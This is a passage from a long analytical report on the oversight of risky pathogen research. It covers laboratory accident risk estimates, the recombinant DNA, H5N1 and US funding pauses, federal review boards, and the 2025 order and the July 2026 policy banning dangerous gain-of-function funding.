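The estimate combines a rate of three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, an adjustment for SARS-level containment, and a 0.4% chance of a pandemic. Klotz observed that multiplying the risk by the number of deaths can make a return period of thousands of years seem less safe. He thought the true toll might be 50 times higher than estimated, because an infected worker could start a pandemic without first causing a local outbreak. Gryphon had reason to keep the local outbreak as a separate stage, since laboratories monitor and isolate their workers.

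Fouchier and Inglesby joined the panel that discussed the study in January 2016, according to *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies*, a set of slides from NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board. Supporters of the research also had complaints, but more about the process than about Gryphon's numbers. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2016) found few new ideas at that meeting outside the ethicists' contributions, and warned that a long pause might mean important work was never done.

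### Benefits and the choice of comparison

Gryphon contacted everyone who had published an argument for or against the research, and interviewed specialists in vaccines, drugs and surveillance. It concluded that some of the work had critical benefits. Coronavirus researchers, for example, needed altered viruses that caused a human-like disease in laboratory animals so that they could test treatments. But the study did not estimate how many lives the research would save, so nobody could compare that number with the expected deaths.

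An estimate of the research's benefits would have been even less certain than the accident rate. Rozell pointed out that a discovery helps only if health services can use it. A year into the 2009 pandemic, there was only enough vaccine for a quarter of the world's people. Some benefits also have no natural unit. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* (The New Atlantis, 2025) quotes three defenders of the research who argued that scientific understanding should count even though it is almost impossible to quantify, and that it might justify taking more risk.

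Nobody could reliably predict a virus's behaviour from its genes. Critics concluded from this that the experiments had little practical use, while supporters said it was the reason to do them.

They also disagreed about what to compare the research with. Fouchier compared it with natural pandemics, and Klotz with medical trials. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked what the same money could achieve in safer research or public health. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) had already argued from the Nuremberg Code, the post-war rules on human experiments, that researchers should take such risks only for benefits they could not get more safely.

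Gryphon also had to revise its comparison with natural strains. Its first summaries used the 1918 pandemic virus as the main benchmark, but it then realised that the 2009 pandemic had left many people partly immune to that virus. Casagrande asked whether it made sense to stop work on altered viruses while funding work on more dangerous natural ones. He thought much of the dispute came from different views of how much risk was acceptable. Without an agreed limit, even a correct risk estimate could not show whether an experiment should go ahead.

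When Lipsitch presented his calculations at a meeting in December 2014, Fouchier said, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." The calculations were still useful because they showed exactly which assumptions the two sides disagreed about. Rozell suggested using them to design safer experiments instead of waiting for the dispute over the risk to be settled. Researchers can sometimes study a weakened virus, or remove an ability from a virus instead of adding one, and Kawaoka agreed that such methods could replace some of the work. Virologists don't need to know the accident rate to judge whether a safer experiment would answer the same question.

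### What newer accident records add

Researchers have since compiled much longer lists of accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2022) gathered publicly known cases involving especially dangerous pathogens, but acknowledged that the records were incomplete. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) counted 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026) cites a study that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, 69% of them linked to procedural mistakes.

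The totals differ so much partly because the lists cover different kinds of event, but the lists still make it harder to treat an escape as a purely theoretical danger. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, so the absence of viral infections from seven years of American reports was never good evidence that virus laboratories were safe. The large share of procedural mistakes also supports Gryphon's view that human error matters more than faulty equipment.

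Calculating an accident rate from a list of accidents also requires the number of laboratories or hours worked. An infection that spreads is much more likely to be recorded than one that stops with the worker, so the count of 56 leaks out of 70 does not mean that an infected worker has an 80% chance of infecting the community. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed, so it cannot be used to estimate either figure.

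One of the smaller disagreements, over the number of laboratories, is now easier to settle. Klotz had assumed 30 and Fouchier "just over a handful". *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) reports that 14 laboratories were working on airborne bird flu viruses in 2017. It also models regular testing of laboratory workers. If laboratories adopted such testing and published the results along with the hours worked, they would catch some infections before they spread, and assessors would finally have a measured infection rate to put into the formula.

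## Pausing research while its risk is assessed

Measuring the infection rate reliably would take years, and in the meantime someone has to decide whether the experiments continue. Molecular biologists suspended some recombinant DNA work in 1974 until they could meet to discuss its dangers. Influenza researchers suspended their bird flu experiments in 2012, and the US government stopped funding certain virus research in 2014. Work resumed after all three pauses, but most of the researchers and their main funder agreed on how to continue only after the first.

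### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how a newly discovered enzyme soon made such experiments much easier, because any two pieces of DNA cut with it would stick together. In June 1973 scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risk, and the Academy turned to Berg.

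Berg and ten colleagues published their answer in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, or to DNA from other viruses

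"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) called for a pause on some experiments, but asked researchers only to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria. It stated that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile work.

The letter called for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and for an international meeting early in 1975. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The second option made the condition much easier to meet, because biologists could improve containment without first settling how dangerous the molecules were.

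Many researchers resented the request to pause. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut bacteria, wished the Academy had put its case "less pompously". Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits in some areas. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that everyone observed the pause. They had helped organise the scientists' response, and Herzog and Parson, who say the same, rely on Berg's testimony.

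### The meeting at Asilomar

In February 1975, about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had chosen the guests. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on "biological containment", which meant crippling the bacteria and the carrier DNA so that they could not survive outside a laboratory. This helped the meeting address its main difficulty, which was that nobody knew how dangerous the new organisms were and the experiments most likely to show this were among those on hold. On the last night the organisers drafted a statement that matched the strength of containment to the estimated risk.

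| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from microbes that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, inward airflow, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
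| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, filtered exhaust, and thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed that scientists continue to defer work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and experiments using more than ten litres that might make something harmful. They conceded that the first risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive", so they wanted the rules to start strict and change as knowledge improved.

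On the final morning Brenner prompted a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and an overwhelming majority agreed. Only four or five people then voted against the full statement, and the best known of them had complained about the restrictions or the procedure. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end without such detailed categories. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become law, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford would not endorse a text whose final wording he had not seen.

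Other dissenters thought the safeguards were too weak. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, was the only signatory of a minority report arguing that nobody should combine DNA from animal viruses with other DNA until safer carriers were available. A day later, the rest of his panel accepted that such work needed biological as well as physical containment.

The NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976, after public hearings that its director had insisted on despite scientists' scepticism. The guidelines were binding only on federally funded researchers, but most biotechnology companies also followed them, partly to keep Congress from passing stricter laws. The NIH soon began revising the rules, though Fredrickson, who became its director in 1975, dates the first substantial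 relaxation to the end of 1978.

By 1995 Berg and Singer could cite millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. Under the rule of three, even one million experiments without harm exclude an average risk above three in a million per experiment. This is good evidence about routine work but much weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, which the rules had prevented or confined to a few laboratories.

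### What the organisers left out

Berg and Singer confirm that the organisers deliberately kept ethical and legal questions about genetic engineering off the agenda, because there was little time and they thought it too early to discuss uses that were still speculative. Inf'OGM (2025) quotes Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who had attended, complaining later that year that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social implications. GMWatch (2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the meeting had focused "on the means, not the ends". Both publishers campaign against genetically modified crops, but the organisers agree with them about the facts on this point.

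During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The signatories included molecular biologists and bacterial geneticists, so the organisers could not dismiss them as ignorant of the science. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

The participants did not discuss two facts that would have made the meeting look less disinterested. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Berg was horrified to learn, a few weeks before the meeting, that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly taken steps to patent a key technique. The technique's inventors, Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the 1974 letter. Cobb also writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme.

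Criticism of the Asilomar conference grew sharper around its fiftieth anniversary. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argued that self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while, but that Asilomar's approach had ultimately created distrust. In an editorial summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy suggested that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take the public's concerns seriously.

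Events soon after the meeting partly support this criticism. Towns held hearings, opponents went to court and Congress drafted bills. Fredrickson describes half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety". Asilomar is harder to blame for later opposition to genetically modified food. Herzog and Parson link European hostility to the mad cow crisis, which had damaged trust in the food industry, and to suspicion of large agricultural firms.

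A wider agenda in 1975 might also have prevented any agreement. At the 2025 anniversary meeting, which Cobb attended, 300 people discussed topics ranging from weapons to indigenous rights. They produced 27 statements, each of which needed support from only a tenth of the participants. Cobb contrasts this with the 1975 meeting, which had a single limited aim that a vote could settle.

### Bird flu, 2012 to 2013

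By January 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka had already made their altered H5N1 viruses and written up the results, and American and Dutch officials were trying to limit what they published. That month, 39 leading influenza researchers announced that they would suspend such experiments for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and describe their safety measures, and to let governments review their policies.

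The researchers could explain their work within 60 days, but governments needed longer to write new rules. The controversy continued, and in March the researchers extended the pause indefinitely. The World Health Organization and several countries spent the year drafting guidelines, and the NIH held an international workshop in December. Meanwhile, the US biosecurity board reversed its advice to withhold the genetic details and both papers appeared in full, so the pause did not keep the method from anyone who might misuse it.

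In January 2013 the researchers, who had set the terms of the pause themselves, decided it had served its purpose and declared it over. They said they would resume work in countries that had approved guidelines. Most countries, including the United States, still had no specific rules, and a risk assessment the NIH had called for was unfinished.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and critic of the experiments, wrote that many influenza scientists had "engaged in an academic exercise of self-justification". Herzog and Parson largely agree. They conclude from the researchers' statements that the researchers saw unfounded public fear as the main problem and the pause as a way to calm it while keeping control. The Asilomar organisers were also insiders who wanted to keep control, but they asked speakers to focus on the hazards and say less about the benefits.

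### The US funding pause, 2014 to 2017

The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after the accidents at its laboratories that summer. It stopped funding research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more contagious among them, through the air. It also asked privately funded researchers to pause such work voluntarily. Tests on natural strains could generally continue.

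The NIH halted 21 projects under the pause. Because the definition of restricted research covered effects on all mammals, it included some work with little obvious connection to a human pandemic. Adapting MERS to mice to test treatments, for example, counted as making the virus more harmful to a mammal. Some scientists complained that the pause was delaying work against a continuing MERS epidemic, and others that it threatened routine studies for seasonal flu vaccines. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The NIH eventually exempted ten projects, five on influenza and five on MERS.

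The pause was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new federal policy. Officials expected this to take about a year, but it took more than three. Gryphon's risk study came out in December 2015, and the biosecurity board made its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December 2017, the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing proposed experiments, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. About half of the pause, some 19 months, came after the scientific advisers had finished.

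### What separated the useful pauses

| | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | US funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it | Berg and ten colleagues, through the National Academy of Sciences | 39 influenza researchers | The US government |
| What it covered | Two types of experiment, worldwide | Gain-of-function work on H5N1 | Federally funded gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| Who could enforce it | Nobody at first; later the NIH, through its grants | Nobody | The funding agencies |
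| Exit condition | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | At first 60 days, then none fixed in advance | A new federal policy |
| How long it lasted | Seven months; some experiments stayed on hold | About a year | Three years and two months |
| What replaced it | Interim rules, then the NIH guidelines of 1976 | National guidelines, where they existed | Review by the health department before funding |

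A narrow definition helped in 1974 because most researchers could tell whether they had to stop. Even then, *Nature* accidentally dropped a word from the letter, and Anderson thought it banned research he had been doing for years. But the bird flu pause was just as narrow, and it settled little. Herzog and Parson use the moratoria on human cloning to illustrate how a very specific definition can become irrelevant as soon as scientists find another method. A broad definition, however, blocks useful research.

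Both voluntary pauses probably held because they involved few people. Very few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1975, as the virologist Michael Imperiale pointed out on Michigan Public (2025), but the techniques are now widely available. A request from eleven prominent scientists would have much less influence on thousands of laboratories and companies. However, the influenza researchers found that getting a small group to comply does not make its decision credible to anyone else.

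The 1974 pause shows that a pause can work for several months without penalties. Its organisers made their request publicly, and the NIH, which funded much of the field's research, was about to write rules. Private promises were less reliable. In the early 1970s the NIH shared potentially hazardous viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that some of them broke it. The government could enforce its 2014 pause much more firmly, but only on researchers who depended on its funding.

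The 1974 pause did little harm because recombinant DNA had no practical use yet and the delay was short. The stricter containment rules of the next few years probably hindered researchers more than the pause did, because many had to find or build special facilities. By March 1977 Berg would no longer say whether he would raise the alarm again, according to the history magazine Distillations. MERS research was harder to suspend because people were already dying of the disease. The exemptions reduced the harm from the suspension, but nearly half the projects needed one, which suggests that the original definition was too broad.

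Cobb argues that one lesson of recent decades is to debate a technology before it is commercialized. The recombinant DNA patent is evidence for this view. Research on recombinant DNA was still mostly academic when scientists met at Asilomar in 1975, but some of the participants' universities already stood to profit from the patent. A few years later, a voluntary pause would have had to overcome much larger financial interests.

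The pauses differed most clearly in what had to happen before research could resume. The scientists who paused in 1974 had to hold a meeting and find ways to contain the organisms, and outsiders could check whether they had done so. The influenza researchers had promised mainly to explain their work, which they could do without changing anything. In 2014 the government set a demanding condition but no deadline, so the halted projects had to wait for officials as well as for the evidence.

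Even a checkable condition for ending a pause is less convincing when the people who want to resume work decide whether they have met it. Herzog and Parson argue that exit conditions must be strict enough to give others confidence in the decision. The Asilomar organisers chose the question and the participants, then drafted the answer. The NIH partly corrected this by holding public hearings before it issued its guidelines. People outside the field can decide whether work resumes, even if the technical question is as narrow as it was in 1975.

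The people responsible for ending a pause also have to remain in place long enough to decide. In 1975 the US government lifted a pause on funding research with human embryos and fetuses, but required an ethics board to review proposals. The board's charter and funding ran out in 1980 and nobody renewed them, so the pause, though officially over, continued by default until Congress replaced it with a legal ban in 1985. Whoever sets a condition for ending a pause should therefore also say what happens if the body responsible for it misses its deadline or ceases to exist.

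## Running a standing review board for pathogen research

The 2014 funding pause ended when the US health department agreed to examine risky proposals one at a time. A permanent board can do this without stopping a whole field. The United States has run such boards since the 1970s. How much they achieved depended on who sat on them, which proposals reached them, whether their advice was binding, and how much of their work was public.

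### The recombinant DNA committee and its local counterparts

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the Asilomar rules in 1975. Nearly all its first members were scientists. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged it and added non-scientists, such as lawyers and ethicists. The committee met in public. Before the NIH made a major change to its guidelines or allowed an experiment they prohibited, it published the proposal, invited comments and heard the committee's advice. The NIH director made the final decision and could ignore that advice, though the public would have known if he did.

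Meeting in public did not guarantee that the committee justified its decisions well. In 1983 the NIH followed the committee's advice and approved the first outdoor release of engineered bacteria, which researchers in California hoped would protect crops from frost. Opponents sued, and a federal judge blocked the release in 1984. An appeals court agreed the next year that the NIH had not properly assessed what would happen if the bacteria spread. It ruled that the committee's approval could not replace a written environmental assessment, but it did not find that the bacteria were dangerous.

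By 1990 the committee was also reviewing proposals to treat patients with new genes. The NIH ended those reviews in 2019 because drug regulators and local committees were already doing much the same work, and it turned the committee into a general adviser on new technologies.

Most experiments never went to the national committee. The guidelines leave them to institutional biosafety committees, which universities and other institutions set up themselves. Each committee has at least five members, including two with no other tie to the institution. These committees know the laboratories well, but most of their members work for the organisation that wants the grant. Outsiders have only recently been able to check on them easily, because NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to post the minutes of every meeting held since June 2025 on a public website. Institutions must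 also report serious accidents to the NIH within 30 days, and any possible exposure in a high-containment laboratory immediately.

These rules cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory that grows a natural pathogen can fall outside them. In August 2026 the NIH proposed a replacement. The draft in *Request for Comment* (2026) covers natural pathogens and toxins as well, and extends to privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money. Institutions would have to report every suspected laboratory infection and every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4, among other incidents (NIH 2026). These reports would help fill the gap in accident records that hampered the gain-of-function risk estimates. Public comment closed in October, and the NIH had not issued a final version by mid-November.

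### The biosecurity board changes its advice

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the government wanted advice on biology that could help someone make a weapon. In 2004 it created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts with no power to stop research. Under the charter in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the board advises the health secretary and the NIH director, and the NIH's own policy office staffs it. The estimate in the charter for the board's staff support is a fifth of one person's working year.

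The two H5N1 papers tested this arrangement in 2011. The microbiologist David Relman, then a member, told The New Atlantis that the board at first unanimously wanted the authors to announce that bird flu could evolve to spread between mammals but leave out the exact mutations, so that nobody could copy the virus. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers and recommended publishing them in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

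The majority cited the value of the results to science and public health. Francis Collins, the NIH director, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute that had funded the experiments, supported publication. Relman was among those who still thought it was too dangerous.

The board's change of mind was not in itself a failure, since it had new versions of the papers to read. The process was weak because the government asked for advice too late and the agency asking had paid for the work. By late 2011 the viruses already existed, so the board could influence only what other people learned about them. Relman later argued that such research should be examined before it starts, when the question is whether anyone should do it at all.

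The government took a partial step in this direction in 2012 with a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that could readily be used to cause harm. Funding agencies had to look for seven kinds of experiment, such as those that made a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to drugs. The policy covered only 15 pathogens and toxins.

### The 2017 framework and its three known reviews

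The procedure that ended the funding pause in December 2017 applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which researchers had made more transmissible or more virulent in humans. If a funding agency such as the NIH thought a proposal was reasonably likely to create or use one, it referred the proposal to a committee in the health department. The committee could recommend approval, refusal or changes, but the agency made the final decision. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klotz and Koblentz called the procedure's principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

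Only three projects are known to have gone through the committee's review. Two had begun before the pause, and the committee let them resume. It approved the third with modifications, but the money eventually went to alternative approaches. As far as The New Atlantis could tell, the committee never rejected a proposal outright.

Three cases are too few to show whether the committee was lenient. Researchers may have stopped proposing the most dangerous experiments, and many critics had wanted projects steered towards safer methods. But the small number suggests that very few projects were reaching the committee. The funding agency controlled which ones did, and it had little reason to refer a project it had already judged worth funding, because a further review could delay or end it.

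The best-known project that the committee never saw was a set of coronavirus studies by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, which passed some of its NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Officials had also left the project out of the 2014 pause. Ralph Baric, one of its lead researchers, suggested that the experiments did not count as gain-of-function because the virus was already adapted to human receptors, the molecules on cells that viruses attach to. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained e-mails from the internal NIH committee that screened the project in 2016. According to the group's article *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, members discussed whether the work needed stricter scrutiny, then let it through on assumptions they had not checked. The case does not establish where Covid-19 came from, but it does show how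 much depended on an informal judgement at the first step of review.

The department did not publish the names of the committee's members, and the reviews were private, which annoyed both critics and defenders of the research. Richard Ebright, a chemical biologist at Rutgers and a longtime critic, complained that the public could see almost no sign of the framework in use. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist who had defended the research, objected in a 2020 editorial that the White House had encouraged more openness. Defenders had good reason to object, because outsiders could not tell whether an approval had been made carefully.

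Another gap became obvious in 2022, when researchers at Boston University altered the virus that causes Covid-19 without vetting by any federal committee. The university said this was partly because no federal money had paid for the experiment, although federal money had paid to develop the tools. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in The New York Times that members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity thought closing this loophole would probably take an act of Congress. The board's chairman, Gerald Parker, called it "a hard one to solve".

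### A new policy, cancelled the day before it began

The health department had asked NSABB to review the whole system in January 2020. The pandemic interrupted the work, and the board did not publish its recommendations until March 2023. The recommendations led to a White House policy in May 2024 that merged the separate rules on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal. Lipsitch, who had criticised the rules for a decade, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he gave the new ones an A minus. He found them much clearer, but was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about the risky projects.

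The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump issued an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

The order also suspended research before anyone had written the new rules. It defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. The NIH issued instructions that June in its *Implementation Update* (2025). The University of Maine told its researchers that the NIH would terminate such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest at least until the new policy was in force. Everyone with an NIH award had to check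 their work against the definition.

The NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so few experts regard it as a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves. The 2014 pause had also been too broad, but it included an explicit process for exempting urgent work.

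### How the July 2026 policy works

The new rules, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), forbid federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of subjecting it to extra review. Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

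1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resist drugs or other treatments, or escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or reconstructing an agent that is extinct or has been eradicated

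It must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming. A footnote includes creating mirror organisms under the first outcome.

The seven outcomes are almost the same as the seven kinds of experiment that triggered a closer look under the 2012 policy, but that policy covered only work on 15 listed agents. In this policy, the outcomes apply to any biological agent and can lead to a ban. Much ordinary microbiology changes what a microbe can infect or resist, so separating dangerous experiments from harmless ones depends mostly on the second condition.

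Research that might produce one of these outcomes, but without a substantial risk of it, counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may fund it after a review, which goes as follows:

1. The lead researcher decides whether a proposal falls into either category and signs a statement, called an attestation, to that effect.
2. If it might, the researcher and an institutional review entity analyse its risks and benefits before applying. The entity needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents but does not require it.
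3. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the two prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot produce a prohibited result.
4. A single board for the whole government reviews the plan and sends the agency a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. Projects needed for a declared emergency or for national security can get an answer in 30 days.
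5. If the agency funds the project, the institution's reviewers check at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan. A researcher who finds that the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

The board exists to keep agencies from judging their own projects, and Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, has defended it for that reason. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and the government will publish their names. The board will report on its recommendations every year, leaving out confidential and security-sensitive details. These are improvements on the 2017 arrangements. But the funding agencies set up the board, some of its members will be government officials, and the agency still makes the final decision.

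| | Recombinant DNA committee | NSABB | 2017 committee | 2026 board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | Scientists, later joined by lawyers and ethicists | Outside experts | Reviewers whose names the department did not publish | Officials and experts, named publicly |
| What starts a review | A proposed rule change or exception; later, gene therapy trials | A request from the government | Referral by the funding agency | A researcher's attestation, or the agency's own check |
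| Force of its advice | NIH director decides | Advisory only | Funding agency decides | Funding agency decides |
| What the public sees | Open meetings and published proposals | Public meetings and reports | Very little about individual projects | An annual report |

Most proposals will never go to the board, because the researcher will attest that they raise no concern. To catch false or mistaken statements, the board may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. A board that audited none would still comply. At the full rate, a single false statement has a one-in-four chance of being audited, and a researcher who made one every year for four years would have a 68% chance of having at least one of them audited (1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>). Agencies are also supposed to check the attestations.

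Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. The government may treat one person's violation as a violation by the whole institution. New grants must state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who obtained money by deception.

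These requirements don't apply to a laboratory without federal money, although the policy urges it to adopt similar checks and warns that failing to do so may count against it later. Institutions that receive federal money must report privately funded work in either category once a year. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

### Whether the board and the guidance exist yet

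The policy gave agencies 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to set up the board. It gives two different deadlines for their guidance, 120 days (November 17) in one part and 180 days (mid-January 2027) in another. In mid-November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. By early December there was no sign of a public announcement that either the guidance or the board was ready.

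The suspension of the 40 projects will end only when the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July. The policy provides no fallback if either is late. Some of the researchers have been waiting well over a year to find out whether their work is prohibited, and if the board never met, they would be in the same position as the embryo researchers after 1980.

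### Too loose or too strict

Lipsitch cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he worked at the time. Now at Stanford, he was less sure about the policy that followed. He said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the possible ways of carrying it out "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

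The policy's text supports him on both counts. Nobody has defined how large a "substantial" risk is, so one researcher may regard a 5% chance of a prohibited outcome as grounds for a ban while another sends the same experiment for review. A footnote allows the benefits of a possible medicine to be weighed against the harm, so a sympathetic reviewer could approve almost anything with a medical purpose. A strict reviewer could cite the definition of the risk plan, which is "not a plan on how to allow" even potential dangerous gain-of-function research, although the policy elsewhere permits that research after review. The lack of detailed guidance is more serious because such guidance could settle most of these points.

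Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases. She also argued that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. In the early 2000s, for example, two Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice altered the mousepox virus and accidentally made it more lethal. A review of their proposal could easily have missed the danger. The duty to stop and report within 24 hours is a sensible answer to such surprises. But the policy allows penalties for failing to recognise an unexpected result as dangerous, so an honest misjudgement could cost a laboratory five years of funding.

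The American Society for Microbiology, now known as ASM, warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. He also feared that long reviews and heavy penalties would together drive scientists away from valuable work. A researcher choosing between two topics can avoid both by picking the one that doesn't involve pathogens. If many researchers do this, the board will have prevented research that it never reviewed and that its annual reports will not include.

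### Whether virologists lost by keeping the argument technical

*How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, an essay published in the New Atlantis shortly before the 2025 order, blames virologists for much of what followed. For more than a decade, both sides had argued in journals, workshops and advisory committees, mainly about how to calculate risks and benefits. Experts can tell people how large a risk is, but they have no special authority over how much risk a society should accept in return for knowledge. On this view, that was a moral and political question from the start, and virologists never made a forceful public case for their answer. Most people had not heard of the research until Covid-19 made them suspicious of it. When politicians took over the issue, virologists had few allies outside their own institutions.

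The essay compares the virologists to American chemists who, after the First World War, defended poison gas as a humane weapon and lobbied against the treaty banning it. Critics accused the chemists of using their expertise to avoid the moral question. The parallel is imperfect because the virologists were trying to prevent disease, but they too relied on technical authority to settle a dispute about values.

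According to the essay, ordinary citizens do not know enough virology to judge an experiment, but this is a weak objection to involving them, because the research depends on public money and puts the public at risk. They can decide how much danger they will tolerate, and on what conditions, without being able to design the experiment.

A stronger reply is that the public was never shut out. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH policy official, told a Senate committee in 2024 that the rules had developed over more than twenty years, with actions by Congress, independent reports, advisory committees and public comment, and that the government had repeatedly revised its oversight (Wolinetz 2024). This answers the charge that officials wrote the rules in secret, but not the complaint about how they applied them, because a citizen who had commented on the 2017 framework still could not find out why the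 review committee had approved a particular project.

A wider debate probably would not have saved the virologists, either. The pandemic killed millions of people, its origin became a partisan issue, and the party that distrusted them most won the 2024 election. The essay acknowledges that partisanship and disinformation played a part. The recombinant DNA committee offers some evidence that openness helps, since it met in public, included people from outside science and kept its guidelines in force for half a century. But it was also lucky, because no one ever suspected recombinant DNA research of causing an epidemic.

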